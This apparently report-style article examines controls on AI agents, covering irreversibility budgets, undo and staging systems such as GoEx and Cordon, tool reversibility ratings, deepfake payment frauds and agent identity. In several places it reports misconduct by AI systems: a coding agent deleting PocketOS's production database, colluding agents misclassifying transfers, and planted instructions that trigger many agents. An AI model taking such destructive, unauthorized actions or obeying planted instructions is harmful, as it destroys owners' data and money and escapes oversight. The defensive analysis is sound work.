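- **Charges too high:** at four times the correct charge, the company could complete only 5% of its proposed purchases by value. This mistake is expensive but easy to notice, whereas low charges cause no visible trouble until the losses arrive.
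- **Wrong type of action:** when colluding agents got final transfers classed as refundable, they moved $1.0 million, and losses exceeded the tolerance in 77% of runs.
- **Recoveries that fail together:** when the market event also cut the average recovery from 75% to 25%, losses exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs.

The last problem is probably the hardest to fix. If fifty agents try to cancel orders with the same few suppliers, each cancellation may be much less likely to succeed than it would alone. The software could raise its charges when it detects a burst, but it has to do so almost immediately. With a five-step delay, losses still exceeded the tolerance in 39% of runs, and a ten-step delay was no better than no detector.

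To see whether agents act together, Mohammadi analyzed 38,452 recorded runs from AgentDojo and τ-bench, another set of agent tests. On average, a single planted instruction caused the same outside action, such as a payment, in 84% of the AgentDojo runs that encountered it. This supports the assumption that a shared trigger can set off many agents at once, although the runs come from benchmarks, not from agents in use at a company. The runs also don't show whether recoveries fail together.

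Leaked records and downtime are hard to add to a dollar total, so the paper suggests keeping separate charges for different kinds of harm. Someone would still have to estimate each charge.

The ledgers also need reliable shared records. In a test on one computer, reserving and confirming a charge typically took 2.6 millionths of a second, but the test didn't save the ledgers permanently or coordinate them between machines. If two data centers each approve orders against their own copy of the same $250,000 budget, the company could commit $500,000.

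Finally, the design works only if the software correctly identifies which agent is acting and which workflow and owner it belongs to. If it assigns an agent's orders to the wrong owner, those orders count against the wrong budget. A company limiting its own agents has no reason to disguise them, but a service that used the same design to limit its customers would be open to Sybil attacks.

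## Undoing, staging and delaying actions

The loss that would remain after an action's refunds and cancellations counts against the irreversibility budget. Designers can reduce that loss in four ways. *Exact restoration* returns everything to its earlier state, for example by reinstating the old version of a file. *Compensation* offsets an action without restoring the exact earlier state, as a refund minus a cancellation fee does. *Staging* holds an action as a draft, with no outside effect, until the system or a person approves it. *Delay* schedules an action for later so that people have time to cancel it.

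### What exact restoration requires

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

- **The system recorded the prior state in full**, in a version history or in a copy made beforehand.
- **The actor can write that state back** with the permissions it already has, without anyone else's help.
- **No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.**

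Suppose an agent changes the price of a bicycle in a shop's online catalog from $900 to $90. If the shop has a copy of the old catalog but only its web designer can install it, the wrong price stays up until the designer is free. If a customer buys the bicycle in the meantime, restoring the old price doesn't undo the sale.

Nobody can undo a disclosure, because it breaks the condition about outsiders. Restoring a backup changes only the owner's system. People who have read a message still know what it said, and their copies survive if the sender deletes the original. Compensation sometimes works well, though. Cloudflare could make its stolen tokens useless by replacing them, but a patient can't replace a medical history. Waghmare and Sufi let an organization lower an action's risk rating if there is a good way to recover from it, unless the action is a disclosure.

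### From sagas to GoEx

The theory of compensation comes from databases. A database *transaction* is a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail. While it runs, it may lock records that others need, so a transaction lasting hours can hold up everyone else. In *Sagas* (1987), Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting long transactions into short steps, T₁ to Tₙ, and giving each step a compensating action, C₁, C₂ and so on. If the saga fails after step j, the system runs the compensations in reverse order:

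**T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁**

A travel program might book a flight and a hotel and then find no rental car. It cancels the hotel first and then the flight. The cancellations may cost money, and another traveler may already have gone elsewhere because the hotel looked full. Sagas allow such side effects so that the program doesn't have to lock everything until the whole trip is booked.

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEx*, brought undo to language-model agents. They argued that people often find it easier to judge a result than a proposed action, as tasting a cake tells most people more than reading the recipe. GoEx therefore lets the agent act first and gives the user a way to reverse what it did. For databases and files it offers two methods:

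- **Reversal:** a language model writes a second operation meant to cancel the first, and GoEx tries the pair on test data in an isolated container. Other people can keep using the database, but the model may get the reversal wrong.
- **Versioning:** GoEx holds a database transaction open until the user accepts or rejects it, or uses the version-control program Git for files. This guarantees the undo but costs more time or storage.

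For online services, GoEx records which reversals have worked, on the principle that the model should be wrong at most once. A single mistake can still lose a database, so developers who need a guarantee can supply the reversals themselves. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be reversed. For these, GoEx limits permissions instead, for example by letting the agent read email but not send it.

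Patil and colleagues give deleting a Slack message as an example of undo. Under Waghmare and Sufi's conditions, deleting the message restores the earlier state only if nobody outside has read it. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, call a sent email compensable because the agent can send a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi treat deliberately sending content to outsiders as irreversible. They disagree because Zhai and colleagues ask a different question, whether an agent can still satisfy a user who changes the request halfway through a task, and a correction may be good enough for that.

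In their experiments, an agent that went back only to the first action that conflicted with the new request did about as well as one that started over, and it wasted 14.6 times fewer steps. They also argue that better planning cannot remove the work of compensating for an action already taken. This follows almost directly from their definitions, but it means that designers who want to reduce that work have to change the tools or delay the irreversible steps, as staging does.

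### One task in Cordon

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stages an agent's whole task and then decides whether to let it take effect. Its main example is an agent that investigates a service outage and reports to the engineers on call.

1. The agent reads the application's logs, which happen to contain an API key. Cordon records that this result holds a secret.
2. The agent runs commands to summarize the failures. Cordon runs them in a temporary copy of the workspace and records that the summary came from the logs.
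3. The agent writes a note on how to fix the problem. Cordon saves it in *shadow state*, a private version of the files. The agent sees the note when it reads the files again, but nobody else does.
4. The agent sends a Slack message to the on-call channel. Cordon puts the message in an *effect outbox*, along with its destination and a record of the data behind it.
5. Cordon checks the task as a whole. The message derives from a log containing a key, so Cordon asks whether the channel may receive such information. If so, it copies the note into the real workspace and releases the message. Otherwise it discards the note and cancels the message.

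Each step looks reasonable by itself. The summary may reveal the secret without repeating it word for word, so a filter that searches outgoing messages for keys could miss the leak.

If Cordon crashes just after sending a message from the outbox, it may have no record of whether the message arrived. It resends only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed, and it leaves unclear cases for a person to resolve. This matters more for payments, where a retry could pay a supplier twice.

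Chen and colleagues tested 45 workflows, each containing a risky action. A plain agent carried out the action in all 45. Imitations of existing defenses, such as sandboxes and output filters, stopped 14 and detected another five too late. Cordon stopped all 45, but the researchers built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so this result mainly shows that it works as designed. On small sets of ordinary tasks from two standard benchmarks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it.

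The average workflow took 25.6 seconds without Cordon and 31.4 seconds when a person approved every risky transaction. When the person rejected them, it took 23.6 seconds because the agent stopped sooner.

Cordon did particularly well at undoing local mistakes. In 15 trials across five failed tasks, it typically rolled back the agent's changes in about four milliseconds, and work could resume every time. Git's ordinary restore command left a median of 73 differences, and work could not resume in any trial. A more thorough Git cleanup succeeded in 12 trials but failed when the agent had altered file permissions, most of which Git does not track.

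Cordon can stage only what passes through it. It either blocks a tool it doesn't support or records that the tool is outside its protection. It can't recall a message after releasing it. Staging is also awkward when the next step depends on an outside reply. If an agent holds back a flight booking, it can't email the traveler the confirmation number, because the airline hasn't issued one yet.

### How many tools have effects that nobody can undo

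Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools from 20 Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers into five classes. MCP is a standard way to connect agents to software.

| Class | Example | Suggested rule for the agent | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Reading from a database | Act | 333 |
| R1, restorable | Saving a change in Git | Act, then notify the user | 31 |
| R2, compensable | Creating a database table | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | 18 |
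| R3, hard to recover | Closing a browser tab | Ask each time | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Changing records in a database | Never act alone | 115 |

Of the 203 tools that change anything, 115 (57%) were rated irreversible. The share of agents' changes that are irreversible may differ, since agents use some tools far more than others. A classifier also uses fixed rules to lower the rating for particular requests that are narrow and harmless, such as previewing a file edit without saving it, and treats any call it doesn't recognize as irreversible.

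The ratings are shaky. Waghmare and Sufi drafted them with AI help, and then Sufi reviewed a sample. Of Sufi's 148 ratings, only 75 matched the draft, while 67 were higher and six were lower. Sufi approved most of these ratings in batches after an AI had proposed them, so the review wasn't an independent check. The sample included all 31 tools from the restorable class, but the review put only two tools in that class and 65 in the irreversible one. Exact restoration is rare under the review's stricter reading, which tended to assume that an outsider might see a change or that recovery would need someone else's help.

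MCP has its own labels for tools, such as "read-only" and "destructive", but they cannot mark a change as compensable. When Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels to their own classes, 118 of 481 tools landed in a different class than in the draft ratings.

They also built a guard that pauses risky calls for approval, and replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, to see which calls it would have paused. The runs contained 47 successful attacks, and the researchers could identify the action that carried out the attack in 29 of them. The guard flagged all 29 actions. A simple rule that allowed reading and paused writing for approval flagged 18 of them.

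The guard catches all 11 extra cases because it treats fetching a web page as a possible leak if the agent has already read data. The request itself can carry data out. If the guard treated fetching a web page as ordinary reading, it would also catch only 18. This result supports the concern about outside channels that underlies the lethal trifecta, but it's weak evidence for the five classes themselves.

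The guard wouldn't have reduced interruptions. Across 1,209 runs with no attack, it would have triggered 1,904 approval prompts, compared with 1,895 for the simple rule. Only 119 of the 770 successful runs would have finished without a prompt. That is a lot of prompts to show users who tend to approve whatever they see.

### Restoring a snapshot can erase later work

An undo can do what it is defined to do and still destroy something. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let a second writer change it, and then tried three ways of removing the agent's edit.

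| Method | Later change in another paragraph | Later change to the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the saved copy of the whole file | Erased the later work | Erased the later work |
| Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Stopped and kept the later work | Stopped and kept the later work |
| Three-way merge | Removed the agent's edit and kept the later work | Stopped and kept the later work |

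A three-way merge compares the file before the agent's edit, the file just after it and the current file, so it can separate the agent's changes from everyone else's. When the agent and someone else have changed the same line, software can't determine what the line should now contain, so a person has to decide.

The same thing happened in a database. An agent created a table, and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but also deleted the row. In Git, a common command for undoing the latest saved change removed a colleague's newer change from the project's history and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file stayed on disk.

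Because these tests were small and staged, with the writers taking turns, they don't show how often the problem occurs. But they suggest that a test of an undo feature should check what happened to everyone else's work as well as whether the mistake is gone.

Recovery can also vary between programs that look alike. When the researchers closed and reopened a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain text box, the text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three. An agent's designer can't assume that closing a tab is reversible without knowing which browser and editor the user has.

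### Wikipedia's reliance on reversion

Wikipedia lets people edit most of its pages without proving who they are. It keeps the earlier versions of each page, so almost anyone who notices damage can restore one in a few clicks. How much harm a bad edit does depends mainly on how quickly somebody notices it.

Fernanda Viégas, Martin Wattenberg and Kushal Dave measured how quickly vandalism on Wikipedia was repaired in *Studying Cooperation and Conflict between Authors with history flow Visualizations* (2004). When someone deleted most of a page, the median time to repair was 2.8 minutes, but the average was 7.7 days because a few deletions went unnoticed for a very long time. If the vandal had also added an obscenity, the median was 1.7 minutes.

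The number of people who see damage to a Wikipedia page matters more than how long the damage lasts. *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia* (2007), by Reid Priedhorsky and colleagues, estimated that number. Editors repaired 42% of the damage before anyone was likely to have seen it, but Wikipedia is so popular that the rest still led to hundreds of millions of views of damaged pages.

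Programs now revert many of the damaging edits on Wikipedia. *When the Levee Breaks* (2013), by Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker, treats four breakdowns of one such program, ClueBot NG, in the first half of 2011 as a natural experiment. Without the bot, damaging edits took almost twice as long to revert, though people eventually reverted them.

These figures are old and mostly describe damage that is easy to recognize. A plausible lie can last much longer. In 2005, a false claim linking the journalist John Seigenthaler to the Kennedy assassinations stayed on Wikipedia for about four months.

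Wikipedia therefore also lets administrators block accounts and IP addresses and restrict frequently attacked pages, often to accounts that are at least four days old and have made ten edits. Automatic filters can stop some edits before they appear. If someone posts a private address or phone number, reverting the edit isn't enough, because the old version stays in the public history. Administrators can hide that version, but they can't remove copies that readers have already made.

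Wikipedia's system works because repairing damage is usually easier than causing it, but AI-written text weakens that advantage. Someone can generate a long article in seconds, and a volunteer may need hours to find out that its sources don't exist. In August 2025, editors of the English Wikipedia agreed that administrators could delete pages without the usual week of discussion if the text showed clear signs that nobody had checked it, such as invented references or remarks addressed to a chatbot's user. In March 2026, they banned using language models to write or rewrite articles, with exceptions for light copyediting and translation. The deletion rule seems easier to enforce than the ban because it depends on visible faults in the text and doesn't require proof of how it was written.

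### What PocketOS lost and how it came back

The deletion of a database at PocketOS, a car-rental software company, shows why it matters who can restore data. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave his account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* while the data was still missing. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent ran into a problem with a password or key and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume on Railway. The volume held the company's live database.

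Crane's newest usable backup was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to pick up cars, and the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of the newest customers had no account in the restored database, but the payment system was still billing them.

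Accounts differ on what happened to the more recent backups. Crane, citing Railway's documentation, wrote that they were stored in the same volume as the data and were deleted with it. Abdelwahab wrote that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable to the customer. Both could be true, since the customer's backups are separate from Railway's disaster backups. Railway's chief executive said in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) that his team restored the data within 30 minutes of making contact with Crane. Crane confirmed this and announced the recovery on Sunday.

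The restoration was quick, but PocketOS couldn't do it itself, so it went about two days without its recent data. Another customer seems to have been less fortunate. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a user called antjanlaban reported deleting the wrong volume through the same API on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, and didn't mention disaster backups. A backup that only the hosting company can reach is valuable, but customers shouldn't rely on it.

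Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May that the company had extended its 48-hour delay to deletions through the API. According to Abdelwahab, Railway now delays deleting the backups as well. The delay apparently doesn't cover *wiping* a volume, which empties it without deleting it. Railway's guide *Back Up and Restore Postgres* warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. A reply in *Production Data Loss* (2026), a May thread on Railway's forum, mentions the 48-hour period only for deleted volumes and treats wiped ones as a separate, worse case.

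The guide says that if someone deletes the volume or the whole project, only copies exported elsewhere survive. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) argues more generally that the means of recovery must lie outside whatever the failure can reach. She warns that a recovery plan can pass its tests while depending on credentials that, if stolen, would let the thief destroy the backups too. Railway's own example may have this problem, because it creates the storage for the exported copies inside the same project, where a token with access to the whole account might reach it. The guide also allows storage outside Railway, which is safer if the agent has no credentials for it.

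Railway's dashboard also uses staging. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (2026), a customer reported in May that Railway's built-in agent had replaced a database volume with an empty one. Railway's support bot replied that the customer's screenshots showed the change had only been staged, then discarded without taking effect. If the bot read the screenshots correctly, staging prevented a repeat of the PocketOS incident.

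### Mandatory delays and Compound's timelock

A 48-hour delay helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. Crane knew within minutes, but a business that closes for a long weekend could reopen after the 48 hours had passed. Railway's dashboard emails the owner a link for restoring a deleted volume, which helps if the owner is checking email.

Nobody can normally reverse a blockchain transaction, so developers often build in a delay called a *timelock*. Compound, a lending service on Ethereum, applies one to changes in its rules. After holders of its COMP token vote for a change, a program holds it in a public queue for at least two days before anyone can carry it out. During that time, users who object can withdraw their money, and the change can be canceled if someone finds a fault.

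In September 2021 an approved update to Compound took effect with a bug that gave some users far too many COMP tokens. The waiting period before the update had not helped, because nobody spotted the bug, and the same requirement then delayed the repair. Robert Leshner, Compound's founder, wrote that nobody could switch off the payments and that any fix would need the full seven-day process of review, voting and waiting.

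Leshner put the maximum loss at 280,000 tokens, then worth about $80 million, because the faulty program held no more than that. This accidental cap rose a few days later, before the fix could take effect, when someone used a function open to everybody to move roughly 200,000 more tokens into the program.

A shorter delay would have brought the fix sooner but given users less warning of a harmful change. It may be better to let operators pause a system immediately while still delaying changes to it. Ronin's operators could pause their bridge within minutes of the second withdrawal, and a pause is usually easier to reverse than a payment. Compound had a guardian who could pause some functions, such as new loans, but not the COMP payments. An emergency stop also needs careful limits, because whoever controls it can shut out honest users, and the system must ensure that only the right people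 can use it.

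## Harm within the limits, and what identity is still needed for

A thief who gets into a supplier's email account can ask one customer to send the next payment to a new bank account. The email account has permission to send messages, one message is far below any rate limit, and the message needn't contain private data. A cap on the supplier's payments doesn't help, because the customer would lose the money. The supplier would send much the same email if it really had changed banks.

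*Residual exploitation* is the misuse that remains possible when every limit works as designed. A limit can check what a request contains, such as its amount or destination, but the request usually doesn't include the reason for it. Tightening the limit to prevent misuse therefore also blocks the same request when it is made honestly.

Payments have the same problem. According to IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm and Tricked CEO* (2026), scammers on WhatsApp pretended to be a company's chairman and got its chief executive to transfer $36.3 million for a fake acquisition. Requiring the chief executive's approval is often supposed to prevent such a payment.

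### The Arup fraud

In January 2024, fraudsters took HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) from the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator that June, describes the method without naming the company. An employee received an email that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in Britain, inviting them to a group video conference about confidential transactions. The police believe the fraudsters prepared the video in advance from public recordings of the officer, so nobody on the screen was responding to the employee. The fraudsters ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further instructions by instant message.

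The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week, according to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*. Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, said in the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025) that the fraudsters had not compromised any of the company's systems. The table estimates what several controls would have done, using caps invented for illustration.

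| Control | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Login check on the employee | None, since the real employee made the transfers |
| Call to the chief financial officer on a known number | Exposes the fraud before the first transfer |
| Cap of HK$5 million per transfer | 40 transfers instead of 15, with the same loss |
| Cap of HK$5 million per day | Loss of at most HK$35 million in seven days |
| Second approver who attended the fake meeting | Probably none |
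| Second approver who checked independently | Probably stops the payments |

An identity check would have helped only if it had tested the person giving the instructions. The employee had relied on faces and voices to identify that person. Kong reported in *‘Everyone looked real’* that the call showed digital copies of the chief financial officer and other people. Hong Kong's police suggest asking a caller to turn their head, which would have exposed a recording but may not expose a fake that responds live. Greig made a real-time deepfake of himself in about 45 minutes with free software, although he didn't find it very convincing. Calling a number the company already has is a better test because it doesn't depend on how good the fake is.

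A daily cap would have reduced the loss by more than 80%, but a large engineering firm may need to pay a contractor more than HK$5 million in a day. The firm could instead cap the total it sends to new payees. If Arup had never paid those five accounts before, as seems likely, that cap would have limited the fraud without affecting payments to established suppliers. Holding payments to new payees for two weeks might also have saved much of the money, since the first message arrived in mid-January and the police received the report at the end of the month.

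It is less clear whether a second approver would have refused. The fraudsters told other employees to attend the meeting too, according to The Standard's *HKs first deepfake video conference scam involving HK200 million*, and contacted staff by WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls. A second approver who had attended that meeting would have had the same reasons to approve.

### Why two approvals may count as one

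*Separation of duties* means dividing a sensitive task so that no one person can complete it alone. One employee might enter a payment and another approve it. Saltzer and Schroeder's safe-deposit box with two keys uses the same idea.

Suppose a fraudster has a 10% chance of deceiving any one approver. If two approvers judge independently, the chance of deceiving both is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If both rely on the same faked evidence and react to it in the same way, the chance stays at 10%. More generally, let q be the chance of deceiving one approver and c the share of attempts in which the approvers share their evidence and their reaction. Then

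**chance that both approve = c × q + (1 − c) × q²**

With q = 0.1 and c = 0.5, the result is 0.05 + 0.005 = 5.5%. When the approvers share evidence in half of the attempts, the second approver's benefit is cut in half.

A dishonest employee who controls both approvers' accounts can approve a payment without deceiving anyone. The system receives two valid approvals, and nothing about the payment shows that they came from one person. No permission or cap can fix this. Somebody has to establish that the two accounts belong to different people, although it may not be necessary to know their names.

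Even then, two people are a good safeguard only if an attacker can't supply the evidence for both. In November 2026, US prosecutors announced charges against three people over the alleged theft of about $129 million. According to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), the group allegedly emailed a company's accounting staff as if from the chief executive, and used AI to imitate the executive's voice, and sometimes face, on a call. They told an employee to contact a lawyer at a major firm, whom they were also ready to impersonate. The employee would seem to have confirmation from two people at two organizations, but both confirmations would have come from the same group.

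AI agents make this mistake easy to repeat. A company can give two copies of a model separate accounts and have one approve the other's payments. Mohammadi's benchmark analysis suggests that the same planted instruction may mislead both. The approver needs a separate source of information as well as a separate account.

### Punishment, exclusion and compensation

Limits reduce what a fraudster can gain, while identity makes it possible to punish the fraudster afterwards. If G is the gain from a fraud, F the penalty expressed in money and p the chance of receiving it, the fraud is a bad bet when

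**p × F > G, or p > G/F**

If a fraud gains $100,000 and the penalty is as bad as losing $500,000, the authorities must punish more than one fraud in five to deter it. A cap that reduces the gain to $10,000 lowers the threshold to one in fifty. But if nobody can connect the fraud to a person, the chance of punishment is zero and even a severe penalty has no effect.

Real offenders don't always calculate like this. Most of the charges in the $129 million case carry up to 20 years in prison, and one of the three defendants was convicted in 2008 of conspiracy to commit bank fraud. If the new charges are true, that earlier punishment did not deter her permanently. Identification can also come long after the act. The alleged scheme ran for more than a year and a half, and police arrested the three defendants between June and September 2026.

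Keeping someone out over time requires a way to recognize them if they come back. The settlement with the ticket broker Elite Events, for example, restricts the two owners by name. An anonymous system can also recognize someone who returns if each person has only one pseudonym on a site and can't replace it.

A victim can be compensated only if someone owes the money and can pay it. Knowing who committed a fraud lets the victim sue, but prosecutors say the group in the $129 million case turned the proceeds into cryptocurrency and shared them out, which makes the money harder to recover. A bank or an insurer can compensate a victim without anyone finding the thief, but it then bears the cost, perhaps along with its honest customers.

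### Giving each AI agent an identity and an owner

Nobody can imprison an AI agent or collect damages from it, so responsibility has to lead back to a person or an organization. In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft recommends giving every agent its own identity, a named owner, a written purpose and narrow permissions. If several agents share one password or key, investigators can't tell which of them acted, and cutting off one agent is slow because the others use the same password or key. Logs should record which agent acted, in what role and for which user.

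The agent keeps the same identity across tasks, but any extra permissions expire when each task ends. Microsoft also recommends separate roles for reading and changing data, with further approval for actions such as deletion. If the same agent can use both roles, it could be misled into reading with one and writing with the other, so the roles don't amount to two approvers. The further approval offers more protection if it comes from someone other than the agent.

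Experts from AI companies, universities and governments who met in Singapore in May 2026 advise developers to tie permissions to the current task "rather than to a persistent agent identity". An agent that was trusted with a database yesterday should not have access to it today unless today's task requires it.

This differs less from Microsoft's advice than it seems to. The Singapore guidance also recommends giving each agent a unique identifier, so that others can verify which agent they are dealing with, trace its actions and stop it if it malfunctions. Both approaches use identity mainly to establish who is responsible, and set permissions according to the task. They differ more over agents that exist only briefly. Microsoft expects most organizations to keep an agent's identity stable, while the Singapore guidance warns that lasting credentials are impractical when software creates, copies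 and deletes agents in quick succession. A company could still name an owner for the system that creates these agents.

A named owner can't explain an incident without a record of what the agent did. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom said their organizations let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. While 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and other systems, only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. Most agreed that limiting access matters more than predicting every threat, but only a quarter named explicit permissions as one of their two main controls.

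Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, a security company, told Zorz that the business leader who approved an agent should answer for the outcome, while the head of security should be responsible for the limits on what it can do. This division seems sensible because the business leader knows why the company wanted the agent. But Illumio sells products that restrict access, so it has an interest in companies adopting such limits.

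### One credential per person

In 2024, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed *personhood credentials* to keep people from using many accounts to get around limits. A trusted issuer gives each eligible person at most one credential, which proves that the holder is a person without revealing who they are.

Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, proposes building a similar system on the European Union's digital identity wallets, which member states must offer by December 2026. The wallet holds identity data that the state issues to each person. Websites could choose to open only to visitors for whom a person vouches, plus any declared search engines or other crawlers they want to admit. It would work as follows:

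1. The user's wallet proves to an issuer that it holds valid identity data. It doesn't disclose the user's name, but it supplies a pseudonym for dealing with that issuer.
2. The issuer signs a batch of k disguised tokens, using the same blind signatures as Privacy Pass. The tokens expire at the end of a fixed period, called an *epoch*.
3. The user's browser spends one token to open a session at a website. The site learns only that an issuer it trusts has vouched for the visitor.
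4. The site applies its own rate limit within the session.

If a site accepts several issuers, the number of sessions one person can open there in an epoch is at most

**N = k₁ + k₂ + … + kₘ**

where each k is one issuer's allowance and m is the number of issuers. If each session lasts T hours and allows R pages an hour, the person can fetch at most N × R × T pages. With two issuers that allow 50 tokens each, and two-hour sessions at 60 pages an hour, the maximum is 100 × 60 × 2 = 12,000 pages.

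The bound is loose because the same tokens have to cover all of a person's browsing. If an ordinary user opens 500 sessions in an epoch, the issuer must give each user at least 500 tokens, and another user can spend all 500 of theirs at a single site. The bound also assumes that each person has only one pseudonym with an issuer. Porcelli acknowledges that current wallets don't enforce this, since users can delete a pseudonym and get another with a new batch of tokens.

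In the version Porcelli ultimately wants, the wallet would create one pseudonym per site per epoch, so a person could appear there only once in that time. The site could refuse that pseudonym for the rest of the epoch without knowing whose it is. The wallets don't yet support this. The pseudonym would also change with each epoch, so a banned person could return in the next one. Longer epochs would extend bans, but they would also let the site follow a visitor's activity for longer.

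### Privacy, exclusion and resale

The main privacy objection is that somebody still checks official identity data. As with Privacy Pass, the issuer can't recognize a token when someone spends it. But it sees when each pseudonym collects tokens, and a government that runs an issuer could find out which residents have them. Browsers can collect tokens well before using them, which makes it harder to connect a collection to a visit. Porcelli's later version would replace the issuer with a proof that reveals only that the identity data is valid.

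The state could still cut off a person's access by revoking their identity data, because that person couldn't get new tokens once the current ones expired. No social network or other platform has comparable power over the whole system, and Porcelli concedes that even the final version wouldn't remove the state's power. The harm would depend on how many important sites required the tokens.

The system also excludes anyone without an EU wallet, including people who live elsewhere or don't own a suitable device. Porcelli accepts this as a consequence of relying on state identity data. A site could admit those people by accepting other issuers or keeping a second entrance. But each additional issuer would let one person pose as more visitors, and an unrestricted entrance would remove the limit on how many.

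Resale is probably the hardest objection to answer. Idena, an earlier system, had everyone take tests at the same time to verify that each account belonged to a human. According to research that Porcelli cites, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of the accounts by May 2022. Most of the hidden pools of accounts belonged to operators who, at best, paid people for access to their keys, so every account could have a real person behind it while someone else decided what it did.

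Porcelli replies that a seller with one identity per site gives up their own place there for the epoch, but a seller who never visits the site loses nothing by this. He also cites a study of a marketplace where AI agents hire people for tasks that include credential fraud, at a median price of $25. If renting an identity cost about the same, the roughly 1,300 accounts in the alleged Beyoncé ticket scheme would have cost about $32,500, compared with alleged profits of $833,323. The price alone would not have deterred the broker, but finding 1,300 willing people would have been slower and harder to hide than opening accounts with software.

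Researchers have suggested making credentials riskier to rent out. One design reveals the owner's identity after too many uses, and another lets a buyer steal the seller's secret. Neither is part of Privacy Pass, and the first gives up some anonymity to prevent resale.

Personhood credentials don't prove that a human is doing the reading or typing. Porcelli deliberately lets people give their tokens to programs, and Adler and colleagues also recognized that someone might hand a verified account to an AI agent. This fits Cloudflare's view that separating bots from humans is the wrong goal. The credentials therefore limit how many accounts a person can have and leave what each account does to other controls. Limiting accounts would not have helped at Arup, where a real employee used one legitimate identity.

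### Verified access to cybersecurity models

For some abilities, no single limit suits everyone. An AI model that finds exploitable flaws in software can help a company repair them or help an attacker break in. A rate limit separates the two poorly, because an attacker may need only one serious flaw, while a defender has to look for all of them. If the model refused such work for everyone, defenders would lose a useful tool.

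OpenAI therefore gives some users access that others don't have. In August 2026 it expanded its Daybreak program with two tiers for defensive work, Blue and Red, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. OpenAI designed the program's new model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to carry out authorized research into software flaws more readily. In November it introduced a stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reported that only a small number of approved customers would get it at first, because attackers could use it to greatly strengthen cyberattacks.

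Approval doesn't replace limits on what users can do. An approved user may have bad intentions, and someone who steals an approved user's credentials gets that user's access, as the thief with Drift's tokens did. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set, though training is weaker than a restriction outside the model. If an approved user is testing one company's website, the model should not attack another's.

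Such programs can also exclude capable defenders. A bank's security department can easily show who it is and why it needs the model, but a volunteer who maintains widely used software may have no employer to vouch for the work. OpenAI hopes to approve more users, but the more it approves, the harder it is to be sure that all of them are trustworthy.

Restricting access also works only while other models are less capable. The experts who met in Singapore estimated that models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by three to twelve months, depending on the capability. Once a downloadable model can find the same flaws, attackers no longer need OpenAI's approval, so defenders have to use their early access to fix the flaws they find before then.
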